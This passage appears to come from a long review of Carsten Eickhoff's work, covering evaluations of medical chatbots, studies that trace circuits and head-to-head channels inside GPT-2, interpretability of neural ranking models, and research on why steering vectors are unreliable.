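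The gain is modest, and the method slightly favoured GPT-4 because the researchers excluded five facts that its letters had left out. The readers were also not ill or worried, and most of those whose education was recorded had a university degree.

### Testing the claims for GPT-5

Eickhoff has commented publicly on medical language models since at least 2023. Science Media Center Germany's *Prof. Dr. Carsten Eickhoff* lists a statement from him, dated 12 July that year, on a language model for medical questions. He set out a more detailed position in a paper he co-wrote after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. At the launch, a cancer patient described uploading her pathology report to ChatGPT and using its advice when her doctors disagreed about radiation therapy.

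*Clinical Accuracy and Safety Concerns Following GPT-5 Public Demonstration in Cancer Care* (Capobianco, Della Penna and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 100 past cases of cancers of the digestive system from a Tübingen tumour board. GPT-5 agreed with the board in 85 cases, as did the older GPT-4o, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini agreed in 79. The differences were not statistically significant. GPT-5's agreement ranged from 70% for colorectal cancer to 100% for cancer of the oesophagus, but there were only 20 cases of each type.

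These figures look far better than those of the molecular tumour board system, but the test was easier. The researchers sorted treatments into nine broad categories, such as surgery or drug treatment, and counted a match if GPT-5 named the right category, so it could get credit while recommending the wrong drug. The test was also too small, at 100 cases, to rule out a modest improvement over GPT-4o. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* (2025) found progress in a neighbouring field. GPT-5 scored 92.8% on a specialist exam, more than GPT-4, and rarely invented facts in 60 realistic cases, although the study recommended that experts check its output.

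Capobianco and colleagues also called for regulation. They want companies that present AI-based health products to disclose error rates and the limits of their testing. They would ban uploads of identifiable patient documents to platforms outside health regulation, unless the patient gives informed consent and the platform guarantees secure processing. They also want independent tests of health claims on standard public datasets.

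The last demand has a drawback, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. The Tübingen cases were private, so this is unlikely, but other researchers can't easily repeat the test. Eickhoff has also worked on evaluation more broadly. The Health NLP Lab lists him as one of 15 co-authors on "Benchmarking is Broken - Don't Let AI be Its Own Judge", a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

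### "Half of AI health answers are wrong"

In May 2026, Eickhoff wrote an article for the general public, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, first published by The Conversation. It discusses a BMJ Open study by other researchers, who asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers.

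The headline overstates the study's findings. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), a press release, reports that the experts rated 30% of the answers "somewhat" problematic and 20% "highly" problematic. An answer was problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The researchers also looked for missing information and for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, so a problematic answer isn't necessarily false. Eickhoff's text uses the word "problematic", but it lists the combined half alongside the 20% and the 30% as if they were three separate groups.

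The two accounts also differ on Grok. The press release calls 58% of Grok's answers highly problematic, while Eickhoff calls them problematic. His version is more likely to be right. The chatbots gave only about 50 highly problematic answers in total, and if 29 were Grok's, it would be odd for the release to report no significant difference in quality between the chatbots.

The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025 with questions designed to push them toward bad advice. Eickhoff mentions both facts and says that neutral questions would probably have produced lower error rates. He argues that the conditions still reflect ordinary use, since most people rely on free versions and word their questions carelessly. His point about wording is fair, but the free versions tested were 15 months old when he wrote, so the study is weak evidence about the versions people were using by then.

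He cites three newer studies to show that the problem is more general. In one, from February 2026, chatbots gave the right medical answer almost 95% of the time on their own, but people using them got it less than 35% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. In another, 21 models usually failed to suggest the right set of possible diagnoses from a patient's age, sex and symptoms, but were more than 90% accurate once they had examination and laboratory results. In the third, chatbots repeated and elaborated on invented medical terms.

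Eickhoff considers these results consistent with one another, but they point to different weaknesses. The first two suggest that the models often have the necessary knowledge and that much of the problem comes from what people tell them and how people use the answers, so better models alone may not solve it.

He advises readers to check any health claim a chatbot makes, to be wary of confident answers without caveats, and to treat references as leads that need verifying. In the BMJ Open study, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts. He considers chatbots useful for summarising complex topics and preparing questions for a doctor, but not as "stand-alone medical authorities".

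Eickhoff says the errors occur because language models "do not know things" and only predict the most likely next word. That is a useful warning for patients, but his own research gives a more complex account. In a 2023 paper, for example, he, Merullo and Pavlick found that models often use a specific computation to arrive at the predicted word.

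## Experiments inside transformer models

Given the text "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", the language model GPT-2 rates "Matthew" as a more likely next word than "Robert". Kevin Wang and colleagues published an explanation of how it does this in 2022, and Eickhoff's two transformer papers with Merullo and Pavlick build on that explanation.

For each word in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier words and copies information from those with the highest weights. It adds this information to the word's residual stream, a vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. A head in one layer can therefore affect a head several layers later.

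A circuit is a small set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. In the circuit for the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "Robert". These later heads, called mover heads, then copy the remaining name into the prediction.

Researchers find such circuits by path patching, which measures how one component affects another. It needs two nearly identical texts. Here text A is the one above, and text B ends with "Matthew gave a ring to", so the right answer is "Robert". The method takes four runs:

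1. Run the model on A and store the output of every component.
2. Do the same for B.
3. Run B again, but give one head (the sender) its output from A. Hold the other heads at their stored values for B, except for a chosen receiver, which recalculates its output.
4. Run B once more with the receiver's new output, and measure how far the prediction moves from "Robert" towards "Matthew".

Researchers start with the heads that affect the prediction directly and work backwards to the heads that feed them.

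### One circuit for two tasks

A common criticism of this research was that each circuit explained only one task. If a model had a separate circuit for everything it did, a full list of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

Merullo and colleagues therefore compared the name task with a task about colours. Their prompts list three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of one of them. They used GPT-2 Medium because the smaller model in Wang's study did badly on colours, and first confirmed that the name circuit also exists in the larger one. The two tasks turned out to involve similar steps:

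| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | "Robert" occurs twice | "Pencil" occurs twice |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads mark the name to avoid | "Content gatherer" heads mark the object in question |
| Produce the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew", and a negative mover head makes "Robert" less likely | Mover heads copy "blue" |

At each stage of path patching, the researchers kept the most important 2% of heads. This left 32 heads, and both tasks used 25 of them (78%). Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover head mattered only for names, and three content gatherers only for colours. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy on colours fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three options. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads had no effect.

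Even without intervention, GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, though it always named one of the three colours. The inhibition heads were active, but they did not single out the wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

The researchers had to know the right answer to decide which colours to suppress, so this was not a practical repair. Part of the gain was almost automatic, because the negative mover head makes whatever it attends to less likely. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5% and reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

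It is unclear why the model fails to use its inhibition heads this way. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so this information may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run.

The 78% overlap is specific to the name and colour tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy. They also acknowledge that overlap can't be measured exactly, because researchers have no firm rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit. Overlap was much lower for other tasks. One task was to complete a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and only 4 of the 18 components in its circuit also belonged to the colour circuit. For naming capital cities, 4 of 16 components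 belonged to both the name and colour circuits.

The overlap also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most directly affected the answer in each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although in XL several of the heads important for names also acted as mover heads on the colour task. Larger models may therefore reuse a kind of step without reusing the same heads.

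Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found more recent evidence of reuse in a different pair of tasks. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, they gave the model Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and looked for heads that responded to how often each symbol occurred. They then tested eight of these heads on a task in ordinary English, in which the model read 16 reports and judged which of two claims had more support. Disabling the heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

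Some heads that weigh symbols therefore also help weigh written evidence. But even within the symbol tasks, heads that Li and colleagues selected for one ordering of the symbols sometimes worked poorly for another. Pythia-410M is about the size of GPT-2 Medium, so the study also does not show whether larger models reuse individual heads.

### Channels between heads

The circuit paper showed which heads affect each other, but not how the signal travels. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues looked for communication channels, small subspaces of the residual stream through which one head passes a signal to a later one. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small and started from the composition score, an existing measure that needs only the model's weights:

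CS(W1, W2) = ||W1W2|| / (||W1|| ||W2||)

The matrix W1 describes what the earlier head writes, and W2 describes what the later head reads. The bars stand for the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is high if the earlier head writes mostly in directions that the later head reads.

The score was too noisy to be useful on whole heads, where pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues solved this with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head's matrix splits into only 64 parts.

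A simplified calculation shows why splitting helps. Suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions, all random except for one that they share. Their composition score is about 0.039, barely above the 0.036 expected for two unrelated heads. Scoring the 64 parts of the earlier head separately gives 0.125 for the shared direction and still about 0.036 for the others.

The real heads showed a similar pattern, and their channels had only one or two dimensions. In one inhibition head, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average for its 64 parts when paired with a mover head. A head that detects repeated words sent its signal to the inhibition heads through two parts.

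To test whether the model relied on these channels, the researchers removed them one at a time. They measured an inhibition score, the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing one part from one inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14%, though for one of the four heads it barely changed. The drops are modest partly because the other inhibition heads kept working. The researchers then kept only the top-scoring of the 64 parts in each inhibition head. The score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so a few directions accounted for nearly half of the effect.

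The channel carries the position of the name to suppress rather than the name itself. When Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along its channel, vectors toward one end suppressed the first name in the sentence and vectors toward the other end suppressed the second, whatever the names were.

Other researchers had warned that changing a small subspace can alter a model's output through routes the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore swapped the channels' contents between paired sentences. On average, this removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, but made the model choose the other name in only 35% of cases. The channels clearly matter, but other parts of the model also affect the choice.

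They then used the channels to study the difficulty language models commonly have recalling items from a list. Each prompt named several things to buy, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing item. GPT-2 Small got worse as the lists grew, and tended to choose the last item whether or not it was right. The researchers varied the outputs of three inhibition channels together and found that different regions of the resulting three-dimensional space directed the mover head to different positions in the list. The regions became narrower as the lists grew, and began to break up at around nine or ten items.

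Setting the channels to the region for the correct item raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. With eight items, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the model's usual accuracy with four. As in the colour experiment, the researchers had to know the answer to choose the setting. The gains show that the model could often retrieve the item if its inhibition heads pointed to the right place, but they don't show how to make the heads do this without intervention.

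A head can influence a later head's queries (which words it looks for), keys (what each word offers as a match) or values (what information it copies). With this method, Merullo and colleagues found narrow channels for queries and values. For keys, they examined only one pair of heads, a well-known pair that continues repeated patterns, and no single part stood out. Keys may still have such channels elsewhere.

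The main experiments also relied on years of earlier research on GPT-2 Small. In Pythia-160M, another small model, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head that again worked mainly through a single part. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also struggled with longer lists, though less severely. The researchers did not establish whether the cause was the same. Their method also cannot directly calculate query and key scores for models that use rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order.

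### Back to search

While *Talking Heads* was in progress, Eickhoff also applied these methods to search. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) studied TAS-B, a small ranking model with 72 attention heads. They tested the basic retrieval rule that, of two equally long documents, the one that contains a query word more often should score higher.

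For the query "average snowfall nyc", the researchers made two versions of a document about snowfall in New York, one with an extra "snowfall" at the end and one with a filler word in its place. They then copied outputs from the first version into a run on the second. This simpler method, called activation patching, does not isolate the path between two components. Four heads stood out because copying their outputs raised the score by at least as much as the extra word had. Two of these, in the early layers, attended mainly to other occurrences of the word, as the duplicate-detecting heads in GPT-2 do.

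The heads seem to amplify signs of relevance more than they create them. They had a strong effect on the top 10% of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%. In the opposite experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced every occurrence of a query word with filler, and no head stood out. They had selected the 100 queries whose scores changed most, so the effect may be weaker for ordinary queries.

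Other researchers have since repeated the work. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) confirmed that the model stores information about query words and extended the method to Spanish and Chinese. A further replication, *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025), identified a group of attention heads that encode another retrieval rule.

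TAS-B processes queries and documents separately, so it offers no view of how a model compares them. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, turned to a cross-encoder, a ranking model that reads the query and document together. They compared its workings with the word-matching formula BM25:

score = Σ IDF(q) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

The sum runs over the query words. IDF(q) is high for rare words, f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length relative to the average. The constant k controls how quickly the score levels off as a word repeats, and b controls the penalty for length. With k = 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 1 × IDF, two contribute 1.38 × IDF and ten contribute only 1.96 × IDF.

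Lu and colleagues used path patching to trace a similar calculation through the cross-encoder. Thirteen "matching heads" compare query words with the document and respond to words of similar meaning as well as exact matches. For example, adding "Toronto" to a document counts to some extent as a match for the query word "Quebec". This makes the calculation a semantic variant of BM25. The matching heads also reflect the document's length and the diminishing value of repetition. Four heads near the end of the model then gather the results, and three of them give more weight to rarer query words.

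The researchers found the rarity signal by singular value decomposition, this time of the embedding matrix, which holds the model's starting vector for each word. The matrix's strongest component correlated at −0.71 with IDF. When they edited this component to make a word seem rarer, documents that repeated the word mostly scored higher. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that the model uses the signal.

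As an overall test, Lu and colleagues built a simple linear model from the matching heads' attention and the rarity signal to predict the cross-encoder's scores on 12 datasets. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the real scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. But the linear model had an advantage because they had fitted it to the cross-encoder's scores, separately for each query length. It was worse at ranking documents, scoring 0.43 on a standard measure where both BM25 and the cross-encoder scored 0.50.

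The linear model therefore captures much of how the cross-encoder assigns scores, but not everything that makes a ranking good. Lu and colleagues did not examine the feedforward layers, and they note that the cross-encoder might also implement other word-matching formulas similar to BM25. Their experiments concern how a document's content matches a query, which is only one of the dimensions of relevance in Eickhoff's thesis.

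An outside study by Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, supports part of their account. It examined three cross-encoders and also found heads that match words between queries and documents. But the models differed in how they built their final scores. One based on MiniLM, the type of model that Lu and colleagues had studied, seemed to rely on signs that a document was not relevant, while the other two relied on signs that it was. A BM25-like sum of matches may therefore not fully describe even MiniLM, and it may not apply to other cross-encoders.

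### When steering vectors fail

In *Talking Heads*, the researchers controlled GPT-2's choice of name by adding vectors to its residual stream. Steering vectors use the same idea to change broader behaviour, such as how honest or agreeable a model is. The method takes little compute because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. However, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that it worked much better for some behaviours than for others.

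In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues investigated why steering is sometimes unreliable. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, where "yes" shows the behaviour and "no" does not. The researchers recorded the model's internal vector for each answer, subtracted the vector for the "no" type of answer from the vector for the "yes" type, and averaged the differences over 250 questions. They then added this average to the residual stream while the model answered new questions.

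On average, steering worked, but for about a third of the questions it made the desired answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. Changing the prompts used to create the vectors made little difference to performance, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions.

Steering worked better when the differences for individual training questions pointed in similar directions, and when the vectors for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate groups along the steering direction. If the differences point in many different directions, their average represents few of them well, and adding it can push some answers the wrong way. Braun and colleagues concluded that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent a behaviour as one consistent direction.

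More data would probably not make steering vectors more reliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that Eickhoff co-supervised, Braun (2026) found that about 150 examples were enough to produce a stable vector for most behaviours, and the experiments used 250. Braun suggests that a single fixed vector is too simple for behaviours with a more complex internal representation. The evidence for this is correlational and comes from one model and one type of question.

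In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on a more practical task, writing summaries. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. Moderate steering worked for the first three, but only strong steering produced toxic text, probably because of the models' safety training.

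Strong steering damaged the summaries. The models first invented facts that fitted the desired tone or topic, then began repeating words. Larger models withstood strong steering better, but they also responded better to ordinary instructions, so steering lost the advantage it had in small models. Combining steering with instructions worked best. With a suitable instruction, Gemma 3 12B needed only about a third of the steering strength to produce a similar change in sentiment, so the steering could stay further below the level at which the text began to deteriorate.
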